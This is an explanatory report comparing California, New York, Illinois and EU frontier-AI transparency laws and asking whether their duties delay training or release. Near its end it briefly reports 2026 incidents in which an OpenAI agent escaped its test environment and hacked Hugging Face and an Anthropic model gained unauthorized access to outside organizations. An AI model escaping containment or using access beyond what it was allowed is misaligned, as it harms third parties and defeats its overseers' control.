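# Whether disclosure and transparency laws slow frontier AI development

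## What transparency laws are and what it would mean for them to slow AI

A frontier AI transparency law requires companies that build the most capable AI models to publish or report information about those models and the dangers they may pose. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. Frontier models are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The three American statutes define them as models trained using more than 10^26 computational operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

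These laws centre on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and voluntary schemes and lists four elements common to all of them: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce those risks.

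People disagree about how such laws affect the pace of AI development. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented California's Senate Bill 53 as a way to protect the public while "continuing to spur innovation". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics argued that the law's requirements could burden developers and inhibit innovation. "Innovation" can mean several things here, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a company makes a model.

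### From training to release

The developer first trains the model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, while a program adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The same network then goes through further rounds of training, which include fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the weights shift towards answers that score well. California's law counts the computation from all these rounds towards the threshold, as shown by the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

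The next step is internal testing, in which staff and sometimes outside evaluators check whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A developer that dislikes the results can add safeguards, train the model further or hold it back. No transparency law required Anthropic to add safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, but it did so because it could not rule out a need for them, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

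A developer's own staff often use a model to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it matters for the speed of AI development because a model that helps with AI research may lead to the next model sooner. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still reported significant uncertainty about the size of that effect. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had listed the full automation of AI research among the problems California must prepare for.

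California's law treats a model as released, or "deployed", when its developer lets a third party use, modify or copy it. Lending the model to outside testers does not count. A company can therefore use a model it trained for a great deal of internal work without ever deploying it under the law. Developers also keep modifying models after customers have them, and a substantially modified version triggers the release-stage duties again.

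### Disclosure duties and gating duties

A law can act at any of these stages by imposing either a disclosure duty or a gating duty. A disclosure duty requires the developer to produce, publish or report information, but lets the developer decide whether to train or release the model. Nutrition labeling laws, for example, require a food company to print the sugar content on the packet but allow it to sell a product with any amount of sugar. A gating duty forbids a step until the developer meets some condition or someone else approves. Drug approval laws, for example, deliberately delay the sale of a finished medicine until a regulator has examined the trial results and agreed.

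California's legislature has passed bills of both kinds. The earlier one, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, never became law. It would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a means of full shutdown and a written safety protocol in place before starting to train a covered model. After training, the developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm such as a mass-casualty weapon. This ban would have covered internal deployment too, so a company could not have used a model that failed the standard to work on its own code. The bill was still less strict than drug approval, because the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have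 sued if that judgement was careless.

The European rules require more than disclosure but stop short of licensing. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate large-scale risks as well as document them, but no official has to approve a model before its release. The European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, can intervene after release.

| Stage | Disclosure duty | Gating duty or power |
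|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission on learning that a model in development is among the most advanced (EU) | Have a safety protocol, security and a shutdown capability before training starts (SB 1047, vetoed) |
| Internal testing | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release (California) | Assess the model's capacity for critical harm before any wider use (SB 1047, vetoed) |
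| Internal deployment | Send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months (California) | No use beyond training and evaluation if the risk is unreasonable (SB 1047, vetoed) |
| Release | Publish a transparency report on the model before or at release (California) | No release if the risk is unreasonable (SB 1047, vetoed) |
| After release | Report critical safety incidents (California) | The Commission may have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (EU) |

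The two kinds of duty can overlap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar provision. Formally, New York's requirement is a gate on development as well as deployment. But the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a company can meet the disclosure requirement by filling in a form, however dangerous its model is.

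The frameworks are a borderline case because California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework as well as publish it. If a developer has written that it will not release a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards, the law makes that promise legally binding, and the developer has in effect set a legal condition on its own releases. How strict that condition is depends on how the developer words the promise and how easily it can change it.

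### How California came to choose disclosure

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on how California should govern frontier AI models. Their June 2025 report set out a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish what they do about risk and outsiders get the means to check. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then revised its successor, SB 53, to follow the report more closely. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

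Newsom's main complaint in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whatever their actual use, and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the message does not quite show him rejecting gates in favour of disclosure. SB 53 kept a size threshold of just the sort he had criticised but dropped the gates. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the pre-training requirements and the shutdown capability among the provisions removed, along with annual independent audits and fines tied to the cost of computation.

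New York went through much the same change. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced that text with one much closer to California's. CSIS sees a general pattern in which the most demanding state proposals have failed and those that match what companies already do have become law.

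### When the duties begin

The laws take effect in steps:

- **2 August 2025.** The EU's duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models, with a year's grace before enforcement.
- **1 January 2026.** California's SB 53 takes effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) records.
- **2 August 2026.** The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over these providers, a change that the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
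- **1 January 2027.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the date given in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, begins the same day, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm.
- **1 January 2028.** Illinois's framework and independent-audit duties begin.

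As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois duties have not yet started. California's have applied for eleven months, and the European ones have been enforceable for four. That is a short record for judging effects on an industry that plans its computing purchases years ahead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

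### What "slowing AI" can mean

A law slows AI development if development would have been faster without it. Development can therefore speed up every year even while a law is slowing it, and a slow year after a law takes effect may be due to something else.

"Slowing AI" can refer to three different outcomes. One is slower development, in which the most capable models improve less quickly inside the laboratories. A law could cause this by forbidding a training run, making developers wait before they use a model for research, or diverting enough money and staff from development.

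Slowing AI can also mean delaying the public release of a model that already exists. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, most people could not use it, but it could still find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A law that imposed a similar wait on every developer would delay public access but might not slow the laboratories' progress, particularly if their staff could keep using the unreleased model.

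The last kind of slowdown is later availability in one region. A developer facing stricter rules in Europe can launch a model in the United States first and release it in Europe months later. European users then experience a slowdown that American users and the developer's researchers do not. The American government produced a similar effect on 12 June 2026 with an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to CSIS, the order governed who could use these two existing models but set no conditions on training new ones.

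A law may bring about any one of these outcomes without the others, though they are linked. A developer that releases late earns less in the meantime, and if the delay is long enough, the lost revenue could shrink its next training run. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to do that, so anyone who infers slower development from a late launch needs to show that the developer ran short of money or research time. It is tempting to skip this step because launch dates are public, while most of what happens inside a laboratory is hard for outsiders to see.

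There are three views on how transparency laws affect the pace of AI development. The first is that they have no effect, because a developer that has written the required documents can still train and release whatever it likes at any time. The second is that they slow development indirectly, by giving courts, investors and legislators information they can act on. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The third is that disclosure may speed development up, for example by showing each laboratory how far its rivals have got.

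## What California, New York and Illinois require

Very little in the three state laws makes a developer wait, though each has a provision or two that comes close. A law that never makes a developer wait can slow development only indirectly. California's SB 53 is the model for the other two and the only one already in force.

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. Both the computing power already used and the amount planned count toward whether a model qualifies, so a company comes under the law when it begins a large enough training run, which may be months before it has anything to sell. The $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

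Under the full text in AGORA, the smaller companies must publish a basic report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish whistleblowers. However, the clause on fines mentions only large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would break the law by releasing a frontier model without a report, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause.

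Some dangerous models may also fall outside the definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that better algorithms could let a developer build a more capable and riskier model with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, but it cannot change them itself.

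### The framework and the duty to follow it

Since 1 January 2026, every large frontier developer has had to publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The developer must explain how it sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which it will add safeguards or stop), what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to critical safety incidents and makes sure that staff carry out the framework. The remaining topics are how the developer draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

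The developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard. A company meets the requirement whether its threshold for help with biological weapons is very high or low.

Under California's law, training does not have to wait for the framework. A company with enough revenue needs one as soon as it starts its first frontier-scale training run, because that is when it becomes a large frontier developer. But no clause forbids the run if the framework is missing, and the penalty for not having one is a fine. The large laboratories were already publishing such documents before the law existed, as the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* likewise describes much of the law as codifying what major companies already claimed to do. The duty to publish a framework therefore probably changed little for those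 companies.

The duty to comply with the framework was a bigger change, because the companies' earlier promises were voluntary. This duty applies at all times and can delay a release, but each company sets its own standard. If a company promises in its framework to finish a biological-weapons test before any release, it would break the law by releasing the model first. If it promises only to "consider" test results, it can glance at them and release the model the same day.

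The same reasoning applies to internal deployment, where a delay would slow development more. A framework has to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, so a developer could bind itself to a risk review before its researchers start relying on a new model. The researchers would then have to wait, but only as long as the company's own review took. The company could shorten the review by amending the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

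### What else California requires

SB 53 requires a particular document at only one step, the release of a model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only to give the company's website and contact channel, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A model card, the technical description that developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

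No official has to read the report before the company releases the model, and an alarming result does not block the release. The company only has to finish writing the report first. If staff draft it while the last tests are running, the delay may be close to zero.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and they are exempt from public-records requests. The developer can keep using a model while it prepares the summary and while officials read it, and the law gives the office no power to restrict that use.

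The developer must report critical safety incidents, a narrow class of serious events, to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports come after the event, so no training run or release has to wait for them.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It chooses what to remove without needing the state's permission. It must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not entitle officials to see the full version on request.

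The law also bans materially false or misleading statements. For every frontier developer, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could presumably apply to a blog post or an interview, since it isn't limited to the required documents. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban took effect with the rest of the law. It never requires a developer to hold a model back, though a careful company might have its lawyers check a safety claim before publishing it.

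Only the state attorney general can sue over these duties, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not provide for a court order to stop a training run or withdraw a model. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

### New York: the ban that disappeared

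New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

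MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, described the ban as covering models that the developer itself determined to be too risky. The actual wording was stricter because it did not depend on the developer's opinion. The attorney general could have sued for a fine and an injunction over a release that the company sincerely thought was safe. No official would have had to approve a model in advance, but the ban would still have required a developer to hold back a model that was dangerous enough.

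The ban might also have applied to a company's internal use of a model. Under New York's original act, a company "deployed" a model by using it, unless it was training or developing that model, evaluating it or another frontier model, or complying with the law. The exception for development did not mention other models, so a company that used a dangerous model to design its successor might have violated the ban. A court could have read the exception more broadly, but on the stricter reading the ban could have slowed AI research.

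The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has no such ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm, also lists the ban among the provisions removed. Several supporting duties went with it:

- The developer no longer has to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment, except where its own framework commits it to them.
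- It no longer has to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- State officials lost the right to see the safety protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law requires.
- The attorney general can no longer seek an injunction under the act, and the maximum fines are a tenth of what they were.

Cooley also lists an annual audit and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns among the deletions. The amended law lacks both, but so did the bill that Hochul signed.

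### What New York has now

New York replaced the old provisions with California's framework, transparency report and summaries of risk from internal use, all starting on 1 January 2027. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the framework and report requirements identical to California's. One small difference is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. That could matter if the attorney general sued over a vague framework.

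New York's deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers also need that office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas California lets developers choose a different schedule themselves.

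The office can also make rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. New York can therefore add to its disclosure duties without passing another law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that, according to Governor Hochul, the state could also require safeguards like an AI "kill switch". A mandatory kill switch would probably need new legislation, because it would be a condition on operating a model and the additional requirements named in the rulemaking clause all concern information.

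The disclosure statement that large developers must keep on file is still the closest thing in the amended act to a barrier to development. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the details change. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration had already opened by mid-November 2026, so developers can file weeks before the deadline and continue training without interruption.

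### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois's SB 315 combines California's framework, transparency report and internal-use summaries with New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also has a filing requirement like New York's, with annual renewal. Large developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Law firms disagree about when the transparency reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start in 2028, but the clause has no date of its own, which suggests it takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. The difference matters little in practice because California already requires the same reports.

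Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. A large developer must hire its first auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety.

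The Illinois act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may limit what they copy or take away. The auditor must write a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and must assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

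An audit of this kind checks whether a company met its obligations, not whether a model is safe enough to train or release. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, then skips the test for one model, the auditor should report the failure, but perhaps months after the model came out. If the developer runs the test, finds that the model is very good at cyberattacks and releases it anyway, as its framework permits, the auditor could correctly conclude that the company had complied.

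No training run or release has to wait for the auditor, even after an unfavourable report. The attorney general could sue over violations the auditor found, but only for a fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, which seems right. An auditor who can read the unredacted files makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, so the audit gives more force to any limits the company has written into it but adds no new ones.

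### Which duties are gates

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, defends the states' general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that states should begin by requiring transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The three states' laws follow this approach closely. The only precondition left in any of them is the filing requirement in New York and Illinois, which a company can meet with some paperwork and a payment.

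The table sorts the duties into disclosure, self-set standards, audits and gates. The ban on false statements falls under disclosure because it governs the accuracy of what developers disclose. The whistleblower rules do too, because they protect another way for information to get out. The last row shows New York's repealed ban for comparison.

| Duty | Where and from when | Class | What has to wait |
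|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, review it yearly and explain material changes | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Comply with one's own framework | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2028 | Self-set standard | Whatever the developer has promised to hold back |
| Publish a transparency report, with risk summaries if the developer is large | California 2026, New York 2027, Illinois 2027 or 2028 depending on the reading | Disclosure | Release, until the developer publishes the report |
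| Send the state summaries of risk assessments from internal use | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents | California 2026 (15 days), New York and Illinois 2027 (72 hours) | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Explain redactions and keep the full text for five years | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about risk or compliance | California 2026, New York and Illinois 2027 | Disclosure | Nothing |
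| Let employees report dangers without retaliation | California 2026, Illinois 2027 | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Hire an outside auditor every year and publish the findings | Illinois 2028 | Audit | Nothing |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York and Illinois 2027 | Gate in form, with no review of the model's safety | Development, deployment and operation in the state, until the developer files and pays |
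| Do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | New York's original act; repealed by the March 2026 amendment | Gate | Release and some internal use, for as long as the risk remained unreasonable |

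## What the European Union requires and why its delays fall on European users

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the three state laws by requiring developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks as well as disclose them. But the Commission's strongest sanction, taking a model off the market, applies only to sales in Europe. If Europeans cannot use a model, its developer can still earn money from it in the United States and use it to help build a successor.

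### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act's lighter duties reach a wide range of companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules, a model can count as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires these developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and to give other companies the information they need to build products on it. Developers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, which is the only one of these documents that goes to the public. Developers who release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties,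 unless the model is among the most advanced.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's transparency chapter, which includes a form for documenting a model. The developer must have the information ready when it puts the model on the market, but the AI Office sees only the items it requests. Like California's transparency report, the form should rarely delay a release.

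### Added duties for the most advanced models

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's longest chapter, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

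Under *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, developers of these models must do the following:

- test them by state-of-the-art methods, which include deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using them;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattack.

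EU law differs from California's because it requires companies to "mitigate" risks, while California's sets no minimum standard. The Commission could therefore object that a company had not reduced a risk enough, even if the company had followed its own framework.

It is unclear how far these duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes one way to reconcile the two, in which a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, but the Commission cannot enforce the duties until the model launches. Even on that reading, a developer could argue that the Act does not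 cover a model kept for internal deployment, where a delay would matter most for the pace of development.

### What the code asks for, from training to release

The code's safety chapter sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. A developer first writes a safety framework, the European counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain which safeguards each tier requires and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The developer has to finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The two-week requirement might delay a start-up releasing its first frontier model, but it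 would not delay a company that already has a framework.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. Before release, it carries out a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. It can reuse earlier work that still holds. The Georgetown research centre CSET judged that this process goes "far beyond current industry practices".

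The developer must then write a model report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to go ahead. The report also includes the test results, with samples of the model's answers, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. SB 53 does not give California officials this view of future development.

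The report is normally due by the day of release, but the developer can send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to read the report before the launch. The assessment behind the report is more likely to cause a delay, because the developer has to finish it before release. If the developer later makes deliberate changes to the model that undermine its case that the risks were acceptable, it has to redo the assessment before the changed version reaches the market.

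According to the law firm BCLP, incident reports are due in two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and in five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The promise to stop

Signatories to the code commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, which goes further than anything in force in the United States. If a half-trained model turns out to be able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon, and the developer's framework treats that as unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. Read literally, the commitment requires a laboratory to pause training in such a case, which could delay development by weeks or months.

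The developer decides what counts as acceptable, as in California, but it has less freedom because it must justify its criteria to the AI Office and keep its framework in line with the state of the art. Setting the tier for biological weapons absurdly high would probably breach the code. But the AI Office learns the reasons for going ahead at about the time of release, after training is over, so it would struggle to enforce the promise at the stage when keeping it would slow development most.

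### Who signed

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The trade publication TechInformed reported that Meta called the code too restrictive, that xAI criticized the other chapters for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the list of signatories.

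Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta or the Chinese developers from the Act. They have to show the European Commission another way of complying, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may leave whenever they like, but they may then face the same closer scrutiny. The code's stricter promises therefore bind a company only as long as it prefers them to arguing with the AI Office about what Article 55 requires.

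### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in steps. Under *Article 91* (European Commission edition), it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

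*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets out the final step. The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any of this, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

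The Commission can decide that a product is too dangerous to stay on sale, whereas California's attorney general can only seek a fine after a violation. The Commission's power is more familiar from the regulation of medicines or cars, but it does not amount to a licensing requirement. Article 92 lets the AI Office ask for access to a model but does not oblige the developer to postpone the launch until the evaluation is over, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* described the Commission as able to demand an evaluation before a model's release in the region.

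That distinction matters because the AI Office is small. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A staff shortage would keep developers waiting for permission under a licensing system, but under the AI Act it means that more models go on sale without an official having examined them closely.

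The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covers its availability on the European market. If the Commission used this power against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, the developer would switch off access for European customers but could keep serving everyone else. The article gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run in California. Recalling a model whose weights anyone can download would achieve even less, because copies would remain on people's computers.

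### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. In guidance published for the start of enforcement, the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" that it planned to intensify, and said it would use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, described supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative".

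The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. The Commission could not yet compel companies to give it access, so it depended on their cooperation.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that only some developers of the most advanced models received them because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The questions covered protection against theft of the models, access for outside evaluators and how laboratories monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and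 only then risks a fine for not answering.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the regime more severely. An OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

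What followed was milder. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Constantin adds that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the testing in which the incidents began, because it exempts research.

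All the formal steps publicly known by early December 2026 were requests for information. The Commission had not announced a fine, a forced change to a model or a recall. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also cannot yet enforce the rules on some models because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring those they launched before August 2025 into compliance.

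### Products that reached Europe late

European users were waiting for AI products well before the Commission had any of these powers. The table lists some of the best-known cases from 2024 and 2025.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Arrival in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025, 18 months later | Data protection law |
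| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence withheld from EU companies and residents | EU regulation in general, amid a dispute over data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025, about five months later | Competition law (the Digital Markets Act) |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025, under three months later | OpenAI named no particular law |
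| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025, about three months later | Competition law (the Digital Markets Act) |

In every case, the developer had already trained the model and released it elsewhere. Europeans lost months of access, but the engineers who built the models were free to start on the next ones.

The AI Act's duties for advanced models do not explain most of these delays, because four of the five began before those duties applied. The Digital Markets Act, which Apple blamed twice, requires the largest platforms to open certain features to competitors. It covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024. There would have been no reason for a rule about dangerous AI to treat the two devices differently. Apple also had a commercial interest in blaming a law it was fighting,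 so its account of how much delay the law made necessary deserves some caution.

Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to hold off training models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That request explains only the last nine months of the 18-month gap.

The most dramatic restrictions on access in 2026, Anthropic's own limits on Mythos and the American export-control order, came from outside the EU. Any delays they caused in Europe are therefore not evidence against European regulation.

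### Could losing Europe slow development?

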